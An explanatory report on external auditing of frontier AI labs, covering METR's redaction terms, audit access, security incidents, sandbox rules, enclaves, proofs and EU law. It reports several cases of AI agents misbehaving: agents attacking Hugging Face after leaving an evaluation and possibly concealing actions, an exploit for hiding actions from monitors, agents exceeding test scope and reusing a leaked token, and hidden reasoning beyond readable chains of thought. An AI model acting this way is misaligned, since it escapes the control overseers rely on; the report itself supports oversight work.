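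The two also differ in how they are funded. Anthropic's criteria call for evaluators who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free credit, including $400,000 worth at OpenAI. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it depends less on a lab's goodwill than most evaluators do. By contrast, Anthropic is paying Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

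Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme sound somewhat stricter than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or decide which of its records they may open.

The architecture may matter most of the three things that METR's team can't see. The other two, customer data and legal advice, have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, one of which was that the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next. A model that did could reason about complicated things without writing any of it down, and the chains of thought that METR reads would be a poor guide to its thinking. Whether a model can do this depends largely on its architecture, so even the six people with Anthropic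 laptops may have to take the company's word on this point.

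## Who decides what an auditor may publish?

An auditor who finds a problem may be unable to tell the public. Under the terms labs and auditors have agreed to so far, a company can influence a report from when it picks the auditor until well after publication.

| Control | What the lab can do | What a reader of the report can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Pick who examines it | Who got the job, but not whom the lab turned down |
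| Scope | Settle the questions and dates in advance | The limits, if the auditor may describe them |
| Approval | Stop a report from appearing | Nothing, because there is no report |
| Redaction | Remove facts from the text | Whatever the auditor may disclose about the cuts |
| Withdrawal | Leave before the end | Nothing, if the auditor has promised silence |
| Future access | Decline to invite the auditor back | Whatever the auditor admits about its own worries |

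A lab affects what an audit finds by choosing the auditor and the scope. For example, OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research left out the question of whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. Approval and redaction affect what happens to a finding after the auditor makes it.

### Approving a text and cutting facts from it

A lab with a right to approve an auditor's report can block the auditor's opinions as well as confidential facts. METR says that earlier arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. A right to redact is narrower, because the lab can remove facts but not the auditor's conclusions. The difference depends on how the contract defines confidential information. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. If "confidential"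 covers everything the evaluator learns during testing, the lab has something close to a right of approval.

Some redactions are minor. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the public version left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

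OpenAI cut more from the report on the Hugging Face attack. They had agreed beforehand that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. According to METR, the private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They put the paraphrases in curly brackets and added angle brackets where they weren't sure what the agent had meant.

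This was a real loss because two of the seven agreed questions were how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Readers who have only a paraphrase of an agent's words mostly have to accept the investigators' interpretation of what the agent was trying to do. OpenAI also removed some figures about the transcripts and the end of one agent's name, again for intellectual property reasons. An outsider can't judge whether publishing either would have helped a competitor.

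OpenAI's comments covered more than secrets, and they led the investigators to change the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report. The investigators had no similar influence on OpenAI's own account of the attack, which they did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

### How METR reports the cuts

METR has started putting a "redaction summary statement" at the top of its reports. The statement usually says that the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except what the report mentions. If a company wants to cut something important, METR tries to agree with the company on wording that at least describes the gap. In the OpenAI report, METR explained that the statement also shows whether there was anything important that the two could not agree on.

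A clean statement means someone outside the company has seen the redacted passages and doesn't think they would change the conclusions. It can't cover evidence the company never showed METR, and it depends on METR's opinion of what is important. In its spring 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that the redactions it didn't note included several interesting details supporting its main claims. Someone reading the report for another purpose, such as finding out which company monitored its agents least carefully, could therefore see a clean statement even if the fact they needed had been redacted.

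METR can issue such a statement only if its agreement with the lab allows it, and the terms varied a good deal during 2026.

| Work | What the lab could remove | Could the auditors disclose the cuts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring exercise, four companies | Non-public information about itself | Yes | Some supporting details cut without a note |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Sensitive information | Not independently | Only a broad summary is public |
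| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI | Anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Yes | Thirty excerpts of raw reasoning |
| Pace of AI research, Anthropic | Anything non-public | Yes | Most of the key evidence missing |

The test of OpenAI's monitoring had the most restrictive terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The summary described an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. But OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers can't tell whether these were the worst flaws.

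There is good reason to keep an exploit private while it still works, but less reason once the company has fixed it. The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the test ended. By then, OpenAI had told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

METR had better terms for its November report on the pace of research at Anthropic. It could say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used these rights to tell readers that most of the best evidence had been redacted. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, describes a table listing the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what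 they covered.

Infobae notes that researchers at both METR and Anthropic had doubts about what the missing evidence meant, which makes it a greater loss that nobody else could try to interpret it. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's own view of the bottlenecks had kept shifting, so a second opinion would have been most useful on this part of the report.

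### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious problem. The auditor finds 80% of such problems and never reports one that doesn't exist. Out of 1,000 such labs, 200 have a problem, and the auditor finds 160 of these and misses 40. Those 40 labs get clean reports, meaning reports that name no problem, as do the 800 labs without one, so 40 of the 840 clean reports are wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the probability of a problem from 20% to about 4.8%.

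If labs can remove half of all findings without notice, another 80 labs with problems get clean reports. Of the 920 labs with clean reports, 120 then have problems, so the probability falls only to 13%. That figure applies even to labs that removed nothing, because readers can't tell them from labs that removed findings. A lab without problems that wants people to believe its clean report therefore has a reason to give up the right to remove findings without notice.

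If the auditor can disclose that something important is missing, most of the value comes back. Labs also have innocent reasons for redacting, so suppose that they remove something important, such as a training method, in a quarter of the audits that find no problem. The auditor flags these cuts in the same way as the 80 removed findings:

- Of the 630 reports that name no problem and have no flag, 30 are about labs with a problem, or 4.8%.
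- Of the 290 reports that name no problem but do have a flag, 90 are about labs with a problem, or 31%.

A reader who sees a flag should be more worried than before the audit, even though most flagged labs are sound. The figures are invented, and half is probably pessimistic. If labs mainly cut trade secrets and rarely findings, silent redaction would do much less damage than in this example, but a reader would need some way of knowing that.

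### The right to leave silently

METR's agreements for its spring exercise gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. However, each company could drop out at any point before it had approved the release of any of its non-public information. If it did, METR would not disclose that the company had taken part.

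The four companies METR named all stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and left. Silent exits wouldn't make METR's findings about the remaining companies less accurate, but they would make the industry look safer than it is if the companies with the worst results were the most likely to leave. The right to leave can also give a company influence even if it stays, because the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting a participant that could leave.

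METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced both its offer of a silent exit and its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

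Any careful writer would drop a claim they couldn't defend, but it is less clear whether flattering claims had to meet the same standard. The lack of comparisons also removes a strong incentive to improve for any company that did badly next to its competitors. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### METR's October 2026 review

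Redactions can also change what readers conclude about a lab from its own risk report. On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

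METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That makes its agreement less reassuring, because a weak model with bad goals is fairly safe only until a stronger one replaces it, while good safeguards might still work on the successor. Anthropic's staff were already using the stronger Model 2 when the company published the report.

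METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. A clean report is weaker evidence of safety when the auditor is likely to miss problems, even if nobody redacts anything. In the example above, if the auditor had only a 30% chance of finding an existing problem, a clean report would lower the probability of a problem from 20% to 15%.

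METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could warn these readers, but the readers couldn't see the examples and judge for themselves how bad they were.

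Anthropic may have had a good reason for withholding examples, since the ones that best demonstrate a weakness in monitoring are often the most useful to an attacker.

METR also reviewed the section on automated research. It compared the public and private versions of the report, along with other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In both sections, METR found the situation more worrying than the public version implied. Two sections of one report are too few to establish that Anthropic redacts in its own favour, and in March the company's private answers about Opus 4.6 had moved METR's opinion in both directions. Still, the two sections give readers reason not to assume that the redacted material is harmless.

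### The dispute in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". That month, evaluators also published a letter asking for, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access to AI labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

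In private negotiations, the companies seem to have been less generous. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, one person said. The sources are anonymous, and Reuters did not publish a draft agreement.

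Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions, so it may have been accurate for some. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together. A new evaluator's first reports might therefore reflect what Anthropic would accept more than what the evaluator thought.

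OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The test of its monitoring system did not follow that practice. It began in July, before the dispute, but when METR and Redwood Research published their summary after OpenAI's reply, they still could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

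METR's own conditions are more modest than the letter's. Under the terms of its November report, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether the lab had redacted anything and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material. METR described these terms as following from its transparency approach. They still allow a lab to remove nearly all the evidence. METR has also called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

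*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), sets a higher standard. It recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. METR described the limits of its November report well, but nobody without Anthropic's internal data could repeat the work.

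Protection from retaliation may be the hardest condition to write into a contract, because a lab can punish an evaluator by not renewing the arrangement, without giving a reason. Reuters quoted Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, as saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

### Are these reports independent?

Critics of the OpenAI investigation object to its terms. OpenAI set the scope, could remove non-public information, commented on the tone and will decide whether to invite the same people again. It also got credit for its openness. The critics point out that air crash investigators don't work on these terms. They want neutral investigators with much broader access and editorial independence. One reader made a similar point in a comment on METR's post about its spring exercise, saying the evaluator has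 less bargaining power because it needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR concedes much of this. It wrote in the OpenAI report that the investigators knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their substantive claims and argued that the investigation set an excellent precedent. They implicitly accepted a somewhat gentler report now because it may lead to more investigations later. That could easily be worth it, but only if the concessions are small. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, because they can't see which passages the investigators softened.

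METR's publications since May are better evidence of its independence than its assurances. In May it concluded that one section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR released the original and an updated version of that review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could check whether it had backed down. In October it called part of the August report far from adequate, and in November it wrote that the public version understated how fast research was accelerating. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access yet in the same period, so the company seems able to tolerate harsh criticism of its arguments and evidence.

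Nobody has tested whether a lab would tolerate a much worse verdict. In all three of these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. A verdict that a model was too dangerous to use would threaten far more of a company's revenue, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both candidates for very large stock market listings. The company would then have its strongest motive to redact the evidence when the public most needed to see it.

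The labs have a serious argument for withholding some details, partly on safety grounds. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, wrote in the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat that the company "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. If a rival could save months by reading a report on how AI speeds up research, publishing it in full might do more harm than good.

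*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) distinguishes between what a model's owner wants to keep from an evaluator and what it wants to keep from the public. Anthropic let METR see much of what was behind the speedup and objected only to publication, which is more defensible than refusing access would have been. Anthropic also let METR publish an overall estimate of the speedup, which gives competitors no method to copy.

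Methods and findings are not always easy to separate. A person who has dealt with the labs told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Currently, the company usually wins these arguments over its non-public information, and the auditor can at most tell readers that material was redacted over its objection.

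The labs also worry about what evaluators learn and could take elsewhere. Reuters reported that they had discussed having employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both measures could affect what goes into a report, even though neither would remove anything from it. Staff may speak less freely in front of an observing colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one lab will find it harder to notice that its monitoring is unusually weak.

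## Can access be given without leaking secrets?

Each auditor who learns a lab's secrets becomes another target for thieves. In early 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), so one serious break-in at METR could have exposed the secrets of four competitors.

### What can go wrong

METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. The first began in March. A researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A bug silently turned off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credit on public models.

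METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of credit and produce strange errors. There was also no way to set a spending limit on the key, and because the developer had given METR the credit for free, there was no bill that might have revealed the theft sooner.

In May, METR got a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left an internal database open to queries through its public website. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had probed the same spot in passing, but METR found no sign that they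 had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

Leaking a model's weights would be much worse. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, RUSI, 2026).

Outside tests can also harm people who have nothing to do with the audit. Errors at one testing company, Irregular, affected three labs. Anthropic's three break-ins came from test environments Irregular built, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test. Meta blamed an Irregular misconfiguration for a similar attack by its own model, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

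Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used a login token that another lab's agent had left in public. The institute had listed the networks that agents could attack, but had not told them what they could do on the open internet.

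Such events are rare per run, but auditors run many tests. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 independent runs would have a 35% chance of producing at least one break-in. However, the risk seems to be concentrated in badly built tests, since four of the six runs used the same scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. This is a good reason to check each environment before using it.

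### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them after asking testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic published on 31 August:

1. Run tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that connects only to the model, and keep the API keys outside it.
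2. Check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that each task has a solution.
4. State what the model may do as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a claim about its environment ("You do not have internet access").
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope.

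The fourth rule takes little effort to follow and directly addresses what went wrong at Irregular, where Claude had been told something false about its environment. The first rule makes a test less realistic, since real hackers use the internet. Anthropic is willing to consider exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the agreed scope.

OpenAI's August post was less specific. The company promised to review how it identifies risky tests, when it allows internet access, how testers should handle credentials, and when they should stop a test or notify others. The timing of notification needed review because the British institute did not tell OpenAI about the July activity until six days after containing it.

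These rules mainly keep a model from escaping a test, and do much less to stop auditors from leaking what they know about the lab.

### Working on the lab's machines

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer audits on the lab's premises because the lab keeps control of the weights and training data, and there is no computing overhead. METR has worked this way at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the arrangement is practical for the largest models. Tlaie and Farrell doubt that international inspections of this kind are feasible yet, since governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying.

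The drawback for auditors is that the lab may be able to see which files they open and which test questions they use. If those questions end up in training data, even by accident, later models may score well on them without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

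A stricter option is a secure room, where auditors leave their own devices outside, read the material on computers with no outside connection, and take out only what the lab has checked. Hurel and colleagues list "no-export environments" among the controls against theft. Such a room prevents bulk copying, but auditors can still remember what they read. It also makes large investigations difficult. METR needed AI agents to read OpenAI's transcripts, and a lab would have to run such agents inside the room. A secure room is better suited to a short, very sensitive document, such as a description of the model architecture that Anthropic withholds from METR's embedded team.

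A third possibility is an interface for white-box tests. The auditor sends code that specifies which activations to read or change, and the lab's computers run it and return the results. Tlaie and Farrell cite two existing projects, the National Deep Inference Fabric and NNsight, as evidence that outsiders can study large models in depth without exposing sensitive information.

The lab can also limit how much data leaves its computers. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte each, so with a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than a year to copy it. But the limit would also slow down an auditor who needs to download activations. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, its activations for 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens come to 60 gigabytes, which would take two months to download. The auditor could avoid this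 by training a probe on the lab's computers and downloading only the finished probe, which takes up about 20 kilobytes.

The auditor still has to trust that the lab ran the code on the right model.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that encrypts whatever a program holds in memory, using keys that the computer's operator can't read. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which the lab and the auditor can each check before sending anything. The lab then sends the model, the auditor sends the test questions, and neither sees what the other sent. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running safety benchmarks this way and publishing the signed results in a public registry.

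Trask and colleagues tried a similar method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. AVERI tested the model with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran a private set of questions. An earlier pilot in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, used only five questions and GPT-2, a very small model by current standards.

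Both sides must approve the code before it runs. A lab can hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Checking all of Google's code this way was too much work for Gemini, so AVERI agreed to proceed with some of it unchecked. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that verified the fingerprint. The pilot showed that the method can run a commercial model, but AVERI still had to trust Google a lot. Many of the people who wrote the paper work at Google.

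Trask and colleagues found that the time people spent on legal agreements and code review was a bigger obstacle than computing power. An auditor who wants to follow up a strange answer with a new kind of test may need another round of approval, so enclaves suit fixed benchmarks better than open-ended investigations. The pilot also used a single graphics processor (GPU), whereas the largest models need many connected ones.

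Enclaves also require some trust in the hardware's maker and in whoever guards the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that cloud providers must still prevent physical attacks, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that enclave protection doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies are nevertheless adopting the technology for other purposes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and a design that Anthropic has published.

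### Cryptographic proofs

A lab can use a cryptographic proof to show that a reply came from a particular model, without the auditor having to trust any hardware. The lab first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. A "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing else about the weights. If customers' replies also came with proofs, this would prevent the lab from giving the auditor one model and its customers another.

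In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built such a system for open models with about 30 billion parameters. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. For a request of 4,096 tokens, a proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving 10,000 test replies of that length would therefore cost $640 and take about 11 days. That is practical for an auditor, but it would use half the number of proofs estimated to leak the weights.

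Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that does hide the weights, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token. Both systems prove the output of a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In Sable, the simplified version and the original model had the same first choice of next token 86.3% of the time, so an auditor would be testing a slightly different model from the one customers use. Song's system instead checks random samples of the normal computation, but at its default settings a lab could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

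| Method | Model | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5%, citing the chip maker Nvidia |
| Enclave (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Under 7% |
| Enclave (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*) | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Near zero |
| Proof (Solberg) | Qwen, about 30 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model |
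| Proof (FlashProve, according to Song) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times as long as processing a prompt |

Researchers are also working on proofs about how a lab trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters, but its reported times are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial data, not measurements of complete training runs.

An auditor can use a proof to check which model wrote a reply, but not whether the model is dangerous. Proofs are therefore a useful addition to an audit, mainly when the auditor suspects the lab might swap models.

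### Contracts and cooling-off rules

Unlike enclaves, contracts can cover what an auditor remembers. Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses that require evaluators to destroy data after a test, report breaches and give up access on a fixed date. They also suggest non-compete clauses and a ban on collecting a model's replies to train a copy. Tlaie and Farrell want clear penalties for breaking confidentiality, but caution that such terms should not weaken whistleblower protections.

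A contract mostly works by deterrence. If a nonprofit leaked a training method worth billions of dollars, it could not pay for the damage.

A cooling-off rule would bar evaluators from working with a rival lab for a set period after an audit. If each audit took one month and the cooling-off period lasted six, an evaluator could examine fewer than two labs a year, whereas METR covered four in a month. More of the few qualified auditors would remain available if the rule applied only to people who saw training methods, and not to those who saw only test results.

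### METR's need-to-know system

METR also restricts information among its own staff. Under a system it described in February 2026, METR assigns all information, including about its funding and its relationships with labs, to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". Staff put the level at the start of Slack channel and document names.

The tightest restrictions cover unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model may know which lab made it, what it can do and when it will be tested, and only they can query it or read its transcripts. They work on a secret copy of METR's testing and analysis code, and refer to the model by an animal code name such as "playful-panda". They use the code name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and call its developer the "playful-panda lab".

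New METR staff get one-to-one training in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as the title of a meeting on a room-booking screen or a bet on a public prediction market. Even saying that METR does not have access to a model can reveal something, because a listener can work out the answer by elimination. When staff comment on labs, they may use only public information. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews them, and praises people who handle secrets well.

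The March theft shows the benefit of these rules. The researcher whose server the attacker entered had no access to sensitive models, so the attacker got a key for public ones. In May the separation failed, because sensitive outputs had ended up in a database meant for less sensitive material. METR has not explained how they got there. In any such system, the person running a database may not know enough about secret projects to recognise data that doesn't belong in it.

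The system could also spread clues among METR's staff so that no one sees them together, as a lab's need-to-know rules can among its own. Outside auditors are unusually well placed to notice the same odd behaviour in several labs' models, since competing labs don't normally read each other's transcripts. METR would lose that advantage if its teams couldn't share what they found.

METR reduces this risk by sharing its methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely within the organisation than its findings about particular models. It has also combined evidence from several labs in its report on four companies. But a planned comparison covers only the questions someone thought to ask. Letting a few people read all the evaluations and ask teams about anything odd would help. These people would be valuable targets for a thief, but only a few would need protection.

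### A biology test on a helpful-only model

RUSI's paper includes a matrix that rates how much each kind of access adds to each security risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it helps significantly, and "low" that it contributes indirectly. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, known incidents and discussions with experts, and they expect users to adjust them to each case.

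Suppose an auditor sends questions to a helpful-only model to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor can't see the weights or fine-tune the model. The second column below shows the matrix's ratings for ordinary queries, but several of them change because this model lacks safety training.

| Risk | RUSI's rating for queries | Adjusted for this test |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Medium, since a thief could train a copy on its replies |
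| Reconstruction of the lab's methods | Low | Low |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Bypassing safety training | High | Not applicable, as there is little left to bypass |
| Use for real harm | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High, because transcripts may contain dangerous instructions |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | High |
| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | High |

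The most dangerous things the auditor holds are therefore its key and its transcripts. An enclave that protects the model's weights would do little to protect either. More useful measures from the RUSI paper include staff vetting, physical security keys for login, credentials that expire automatically, and a duty to tell the lab about dangerous findings within a set number of hours. None of these would limit what the auditor could test.

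METR already treats keys to models without safeguards as sensitive. If the key stolen in March had been one of these, the thief could have spent three weeks asking the model about pathogens. A key that expired after a day would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because the thief had also set up lasting access to the server and could have taken the next key.

If the auditor also needed to fine-tune the model, the risks of tampering, safety bypass, real harm and lingering access would all be high under the matrix. The lab could reduce these risks by running the fine-tuning on its own computers and deleting the altered copy afterwards.

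### Is security a pretext?

A lab that wants to avoid scrutiny can always say that access would be unsafe. Hurel and colleagues think perceived security risks may significantly limit outside evaluation, and RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that labs not let such concerns impede safety-critical tests. Google funded the work and staff from leading labs took part in the workshops behind it, so the recommendation does not come only from auditors who want more access.

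Labs' secrecy objection to outside access is also suspect because they accept similar risks when it suits their business. The RUSI paper mentions a contractor that left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models in a folder anyone could open. Excluding auditors would not keep dangerous tests contained either, since the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation.

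The labs can reply that they have restricted themselves too. Anthropic briefly paused its internal hacking tests and says it follows the same practices it asks of outsiders. OpenAI locked its own researchers out of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. The labs can also point out that the break-ins from Irregular's environments and the theft from METR were real.

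Security is a convincing reason to refuse access that involves hacking tests or copies of a model's weights. It is a weaker reason when the access would add little risk, or when a lab refuses a risky kind of access without offering a safer one. A lab that won't hand over its weights but will run an auditor's code on them is probably worried about theft. If it won't do either, even on its own premises, security is a much less believable explanation.

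## What do laws and agreements require labs to show, and to whom?

In the United States, a lab can generally turn an auditor away without breaking the law, even if its security reasons are poor. In the European Union, a regulator can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. US state laws mostly require labs to publish or submit documents about their own risks. Staff who report a danger have some legal protection, depending on their job and how much of the danger they can see.

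### What the European regulator can demand

The EU's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission's AI Office normally begins by asking a company for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies face fines if they don't respond, or if their answers are incomplete or misleading. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

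If the answers are insufficient, or a panel of scientific advisers warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface that customers' software uses to query a model, so this wording allowed for black-box access or anything deeper.

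The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. Access may include a model's weights, the computers that host it, and tools to "inspect and modify the system state" while it runs, which would presumably cover reading and steering activations. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". As written, this is broader than the access METR's embedded team has at Anthropic, because weights and source code would reveal the model architecture, which Anthropic keeps from METR.

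The Commission can also make a company turn off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as is necessary to protect the evaluation, which would make it harder for the company to learn the test questions. But the access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a narrow question about one safeguard probably wouldn't justify demanding the weights.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, the company can object to them but can't choose them. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to reject experts who have had them. This is a sensible check on independence, though the people with the most experience auditing labs are also the most likely to have such contracts.

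The experts must keep business secrets confidential, so an evaluation could be thorough without the public learning much from it. The Commission can act on urgent risks before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the company broke the rules.

### What the EU Code promises outside evaluators

The AI Act's duties are broad, and companies can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's chapter on the most capable models, commits companies that sign it to having both outside evaluators and their own staff test those models.

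The Code requires companies to give evaluators "adequate access to the model to conduct the model evaluations". This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, along with the model version that has the fewest safeguards. Companies therefore don't automatically have to give evaluators white-box access. Charnock and colleagues, who matched their three access levels to the Code, note that it doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

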